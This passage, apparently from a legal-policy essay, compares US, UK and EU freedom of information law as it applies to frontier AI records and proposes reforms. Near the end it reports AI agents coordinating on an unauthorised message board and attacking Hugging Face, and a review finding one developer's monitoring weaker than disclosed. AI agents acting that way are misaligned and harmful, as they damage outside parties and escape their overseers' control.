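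Some of this information reaches the public without a request. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and signatories of the code agree to publish shortened versions of their safety frameworks and model reports where that is necessary to deal with serious risks. As under the state laws in California and New York, companies give the regulator details that their public summaries leave out.

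### A duty to keep text messages

These rights don't help if officials discard the record. In 2022 a New York Times reporter asked the Commission for text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Albert Bourla, the chief executive of Pfizer, from the period when the EU was buying Covid-19 vaccines. The Commission replied that it held no such documents. The newspaper had already published interviews in which both mentioned exchanging messages.

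The General Court annulled that reply in May 2025. It accepted that an institution should normally be believed when it says it has no document. But the interviews were enough to rebut that presumption, so the Commission had to explain credibly why it couldn't find the messages. The Commission hadn't said where or how it had searched, whether the messages had been deleted, or whether the president had changed phones. The court added that institutions must, as far as possible, create and keep records of their work in a predictable and non-arbitrary way.

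The judgment applies equally to texts an AI executive sends a commissioner. A requester with good evidence of an exchange, such as an interview or a leaked screenshot, can now insist on a real account of the search. But the judgment doesn't require officials to keep every message, it couldn't restore any that were gone, and it came three years after the request. US law is similar on searches, but FOIA says little about keeping records. Separate laws cover that, and requesters have difficulty enforcing them.

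### One agreement under three laws

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of the Alder model, signs the same agreement with the US Commerce Department, the British Cabinet Office and the European Commission. The agreement lets each of them use Alder and test its successor before release. A reporter living in Ireland, who qualifies to make requests under all three freedom of information laws, asks each body for its copy.

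| Reason for withholding | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business information | Exemption 4: normally some commercial harm, no public interest test | Section 43: likely commercial harm, then a public interest test | Article 4(2): commercial harm, unless an overriding public interest |
| Internal advice | Exemption 5: foreseeable harm | Sections 35 and 36: public interest test | Article 4(3): serious harm, unless an overriding public interest |
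| National security | Exemption 1: proper classification | Section 24: public interest test; section 23: absolute | Article 4(1): harm, no public interest test |
| Secrecy under another law | Exemption 3: no harm needed | Section 44: absolute | No general exception, but Article 78 may support a presumption of harm |

All three governments would probably black out Larkfield's unit price and the new model's technical design, so the wording of FOIA makes little difference for these items.

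The wording matters more for a clause that lets Larkfield veto publication of the test results. Under US law, Larkfield could argue that the clause is a confidential term of the deal. If a judge agreed and found some commercial harm, the public's interest in the clause would be irrelevant. Under UK law, the reporter could concede the harm and still win by arguing that people need to know whether a company can suppress a safety finding. The reporter could make the same argument under EU law, but would have to show that the public interest is strong enough to override the harm.

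The test results themselves could be easier to withhold under British and EU law than under US law. Exemption 4 normally wouldn't protect findings by Commerce Department staff, because the findings didn't come from Larkfield. Section 43 and Article 4(2) don't require the information to come from the company. If releasing a British official's report would damage Larkfield's sales, the Cabinet Office can cite section 43 to withhold it.

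Officials' emails about whether to sign would be hard to get from any of the three governments, though the British and EU laws let the reporter argue that the public interest outweighs the harm of disclosure. If an intelligence agency helped with the testing, its contribution would almost certainly stay secret everywhere.

The reporter should still file all three requests, because Larkfield can keep the veto clause secret only if every request fails. If the Cabinet Office releases the clause, the Commerce Department can hardly claim that an identical one is confidential.

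## Information outside government files, and proposals to reach it

Even when no exemption applies, a requester can get only records that a covered body created or obtained, and that it controlled when the request arrived. Much of the information about frontier models does not qualify, because it is on a developer's servers or in a White House adviser's files, or because nobody wrote it down.

### Records an agency never took or no longer has

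The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that an agency's right to obtain data isn't enough to bring them under FOIA. A group of private doctors had used about $15 million in federal grants to compare treatments for diabetes, and had built up more than 55 million records on over 1,000 patients. They reported that two drugs increased the risk of heart disease, and the FDA moved to restrict both. Doctors who doubted the findings asked for the raw data. The agency that funded the study had a right to inspect the data and even to take permanent custody of them, but it had done neither. FOIA therefore didn't cover the data, even though the FDA had relied on the study's conclusions.

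The funding agency had also hired outside statisticians to check the study. They examined some of the raw data but gave the agency only a report, so the critics still could not get the data. The FDA later ran its own audit and copied a small sample of the data, which the critics were able to get.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the same day on records that an agency no longer held, in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980). Henry Kissinger's secretaries had taken notes of his telephone calls while he was a presidential adviser and then secretary of state. He moved the notes to a private estate in New York and gave them to the Library of Congress under an agreement that restricted public access. Two groups of requesters later asked the State Department for them. The Court held that the department hadn't "withheld" the notes, because it no longer had them, and that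 FOIA didn't require it to sue to get them back.

A trial judge had found that Kissinger broke federal record-keeping law by taking the notes. The justices said that private requesters can't enforce that law because Congress left enforcement to officials. Kissinger had already refused the Government Archivist's requests to return the notes, so leaving enforcement to officials offered requesters little help. The Court left open whether the result would change if an official moved a document to defeat a request.

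### Records that contractors keep

In 2007 Congress amended FOIA to cover agency records that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". The Department of Justice reads this clause narrowly in *Treatment of Agency Records Maintained For an Agency By a Government Contractor*. Under that reading, files that an agency hires a company to store or organise remain open to requests, but the clause doesn't turn the contractor's own papers into agency records.

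The Ninth Circuit took the same view in *American Small Business League v. United States Small Business Administration* (2010, reproduced by FindLaw), a case that resembles a dispute over chatbot logs. The league wanted two years of call records for a press officer's government BlackBerry. The agency had once had the records but hadn't kept them, and only Verizon still had them. The league argued that a comma in the clause extended it to every government contractor, whatever the contract was for. The judges replied that this reading would leave the words about records management with no purpose. Verizon sold the agency a phone service and didn't manage its files, and the agency hadn't supervised Verizon's record-keeping, so the agency had no duty to ask for the call records.

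Even a file on an agency's own computers may not be an agency record under the law. A nonprofit asked for the web browsing histories of several senior officials, including the budget director and the agriculture secretary. Rao (2021) wrote for the D.C. Circuit in *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* that the histories were not agency records. Staff could delete them at will, the agencies let the browsers erase them after a few weeks or months, and nobody at either agency had used them for anything. The agencies could have imposed stricter rules, but the judges looked at how much control the agencies had actually exercised.

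### White House offices and the DOGE case

FOIA's definition of an agency includes the Executive Office of the President, but courts exclude the president's immediate staff and any unit whose only function is to advise and assist the president. A unit is covered if it has "substantial authority independent of the President". Under that test, the Department of Justice guide lists the Office of Management and Budget, the Council on Environmental Quality and the Office of Science and Technology Policy as covered. It lists the White House counsel's office, the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Security Council as not covered.

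The papers of the excluded offices are presidential records. The public can't request them until five years after the president leaves office, and the president can keep some of them closed for up to twelve. By then, the frontier models released this year will probably be of only historical interest.

Some officials work both for an agency and as advisers to the president. The columnist William Safire requested some of Kissinger's notes while they were still in Kissinger's State Department office, but lost because Kissinger had made them as a presidential adviser. Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, was also appointed an assistant to the president, so his emails about the framework for reviewing AI models could raise the question of which role he wrote them in. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that Secret Service logs of visitors to the president's own office are not agency records,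 so a request for them won't show which AI executives came to see the president.

The Supreme Court may soon make it harder to find out whether FOIA covers a new government body. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued for DOGE's records. According to a report carried by FOIA Advisor (2025), the government argued that FOIA stopped applying to DOGE on 20 January 2025, when the president moved it out of the budget office and had it report to the White House chief of staff. Judge Cooper thought FOIA probably still covered DOGE. According to *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* (Bracken, 2026), he relied on the executive orders behind DOGE, public statements by Elon Musk and the president, and the power DOGE had used across the government.

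Since then, the dispute has been about evidence. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to narrow Cooper's discovery order, and in July 2025 the D.C. Circuit struck out two written questions and five requests for admission, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. CREW said the remaining order entitled it to documents, sworn answers and testimony from two DOGE officials. The appeals court refused a rehearing in December, the government petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, and the justices agreed on 13 October to hear the case. Bracken expects a ruling next summer.

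The questions in the petition, listed in SCOTUSblog's *U.S. Doge Service v. U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia* (2026), concern how much discovery a court may order to determine whether FOIA applies. A win for CREW would get it that evidence, but not yet DOGE's records. After a broad win for the government, if a president gave the review of frontier models to a small White House unit and described its work as advice, a requester would have few ways to prove that the unit was really making the decisions.

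### What this means for frontier AI

| Information | Does a record exist? | Who holds it? | Can a request reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on a company's own systems | Yes | The company, plus any copies or notes officials took | Only the copies and notes |
| A report shown on screen | Yes | The company | Probably not |
| An oral briefing | Only if someone used slides or took notes | Whoever kept them | Only what an agency kept |
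| Disappearing messages | Until the app deletes them | The people in the chat | Only if someone saves them in time |
| Usage logs | Usually | The agency, a cloud provider or the developer | Depends on the agency's control and use |
| Model weights | Yes | The developer, and sometimes an agency with its own copy | Almost certainly not |
| Internal safety decisions | Usually | The company | Only what it sent to an agency |

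"Can a request reach it?" means only that the document would count as an agency record. An agency could still withhold it under an exemption.

*Forsham* covers the first two rows almost exactly. If government testers log in to a developer's system, run their questions there and leave with a page of scores, that page is an agency record, but the full results left on the system are not. A safety report that officials only read on a shared screen is not an agency record either, though any part they captured in a screenshot would be. An outside evaluator working for the government would be in the same position as the statisticians in *Forsham*, whose report was public even though the diabetes data they reviewed was not.

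A developer that worries about disclosure therefore has a reason to show the government its material without sending it. How often this happens at CAISI isn't publicly known, and companies also have ordinary security reasons for keeping this material on their own machines.

Briefings are even harder to learn about through FOIA because the law doesn't require an agency to create a record, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Records Subject to FOIA* explains. A requester can ask for the invitation, the slides and anyone's notes. If the company didn't leave its slides and nobody took notes, the invitation may be the only record the agency has.

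An official who discusses government business on a private messaging app is supposed to copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. If the app erases them first, a requester is unlikely to get them, much as requesters could not get Kissinger's notes. In March 2025, senior officials discussed airstrikes on Yemen in a Signal chat, with some of the messages set to disappear. The public learned of the chat because someone had added a journalist to it by mistake. An AI executive's own copy of such a chat is a private document, which normally becomes public only if the company sues or is sued.

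Usage logs are the most uncertain case. If only the developer has them, the BlackBerry ruling suggests that an agency needn't fetch them. If they are on the department's own network, the government can compare them to the browsing histories, which a program also generated automatically. The requester's best reply is that agencies do use chatbot logs, since Rao noted that actual use is often the decisive factor. The Pentagon has published a figure for its staff's prompts, so someone had at least counted them, though not necessarily read them. An agency that checks logs for misuse or wrong answers could hardly swear that it never used them. How long the agency keeps the logs and whether staff can delete them would also matter.

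Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* describes an old ruling that the rifle from the Kennedy assassination was not a record, because it contained no information in language or other symbols. Weights, being numbers, would probably count as a record under that test. But an agency record must also be under the agency's control, and even where a department runs a copy of the weights on its own classified network, the licence will limit what it may do with them. In 1996 a trial judge in Washington held that a legal database the Justice Department licensed from a publisher was not an agency record because of such limits. Even if the weights were agency records, they would be a very clear example of a trade secret.

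FOIA gives no access to a company's decisions about its own models, such as whether to release one after a worrying test. These decisions may matter more to the public than anything else in the table. The state laws that require developers to report some of this information also exempt the reports from records requests.

### What companies have disclosed without a request

The fullest public account of an AI safety failure in 2026 was published without any use of records law. In its 26 August report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI explained why its safeguards had failed and described the changes it would make, including tighter limits on internet access. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups OpenAI had invited, released a separate analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written (summarised in Protect Democracy, 2026). Roughly 1,200 agents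 had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack.

A FOIA request could not have produced those transcripts unless OpenAI had given them to an agency. It would also have been slower, judging by how long the Pentagon's 2025 agreements took to become public.

But Hugging Face was a victim outside OpenAI's control and could have described the attack itself, so OpenAI had much less to gain from silence than a company whose model misbehaves on its own servers and harms nobody else. The public can't tell from the incidents companies disclose how many they withhold. OpenAI also chose which evaluators to invite, and one it turned away could not have appealed.

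METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October, shows what readers of the public version can miss. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out the danger. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can learn METR's conclusion, but they can't check it against those examples.

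Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critic see material that made it look worse. Under a right of access, though, the requester picks the subject, the agency has to give a legal reason for refusing, and a judge can overrule the agency. None of that applies to a company's report, and such reports tell the public little about what the government knew or did.

### Proposals for wider access

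Publishing contracts by default would not open up new records, because signed agreements are already agency records, but it would spare requesters the wait and the lawsuit. The main objection is security, since a hostile government could compare many contracts to work out which models the military relies on and for what. That risk justifies redactions. Britain already publishes most large contracts by default and allows redactions, which suggests that the rule is workable but does not show that it is harmless. A greater risk may be that the parties move awkward terms into side letters or leave them unwritten. The rule would have to cover amendments and every document that a contract incorporates.

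Some **time limits on secrecy** already exist. Since 2016, agencies have been unable to use the deliberative process privilege for records more than 25 years old, but that limit is too long to be useful for AI, where models last a year or two. A limit of two or three years would suit AI better. Officials would object that they can't speak frankly if their advice will become public while they are still in office, and developers would object that a weakness in an old model may persist in its successor. The second objection is more serious, because companies build new models with old methods.

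A little evidence suggests that companies can accept an expiry date on secrecy. The special protection for bids on other transaction agreements ends after five years, and the Pentagon's use of those agreements has still grown quickly. But Exemption 4 can protect a bid after that, so this doesn't show how companies would react to a deadline that ended all protection. A sensible expiry rule would let an agency extend secrecy for particular passages if it gave a reason in writing, so that it could withhold details of an unfixed flaw while releasing old prices.

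**Extending FOIA to contractors** could mean two different things. Congress could delete the words "for the purposes of records management" from the 2007 clause, which would then mean what the small business league thought it meant. The clause would still cover only information that a company maintains for an agency, such as logs of an agency's chatbot use. Or Congress could treat a company as an agency for all its government work, so that FOIA would also cover the company's internal emails about that work.

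The strongest objection to the broader version is that developers would stop working for the government. Some contractors depend on that work and would have to accept the new rules, but Anthropic earns so little from government agencies that it could give up the business. No comparable law seems to show how a large technology company would respond. States that apply their records laws to private bodies mostly apply them to organisations that exist to do public work. The broader version would also miss the decisions people most want to know about, because a developer's choice to release a model to the general public isn't government work. The narrow change would burden companies less and settle the question about logs.

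**Requiring agencies to keep copies** is the most direct answer to *Forsham*. A federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw already imposes part of this duty. It requires agencies to state in their contracts that the government owns, and will receive, the records needed to document work that contractors do on its behalf. But a developer that lets CAISI test a model isn't doing the government's work under contract, so the rule probably doesn't apply to it.

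The developer can also refuse to take part, and the September reports about OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute make that threat believable. Copies would also be a target for thieves, especially full transcripts in which a model with its safeguards removed explains how to do something dangerous.

Those are reasons to limit what agencies keep. An agency could be required to keep a description of each test, the date, the model's name, the scores and any conclusions, and to leave the dangerous answers with the company. The exemptions would still apply, so keeping a record would not necessarily mean publishing it. But a requester could at least get a list of what the agency withheld and ask a judge to review the withheld records. The requirement would also need an enforcer with more power than the Archivist had over Kissinger.

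**Access for cleared auditors and legislators** would cover secrets that should not be released publicly. FOIA's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, but the executive branch says this right belongs to committees, not individual members. A single member can do little, as Senator Warren's unanswered requests for the Pentagon's AI contracts show. Official auditors also meet resistance. Bracken has reported that agencies largely stonewalled GAO when it examined DOGE's handling of data.

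Companies would object that letting more people read their files would lead to more leaks, and that their engineers would write less down if they expected an auditor to read it. METR's two reviews are modest evidence against this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to show outsiders sensitive material. But they could choose the reviewer and set the terms, and engineers might well record less under a compulsory audit. The public would also have to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence. A law could reduce that problem by letting the auditor publish its overall judgment, and a description of anything a company or agency refused to show it, without permission from either.
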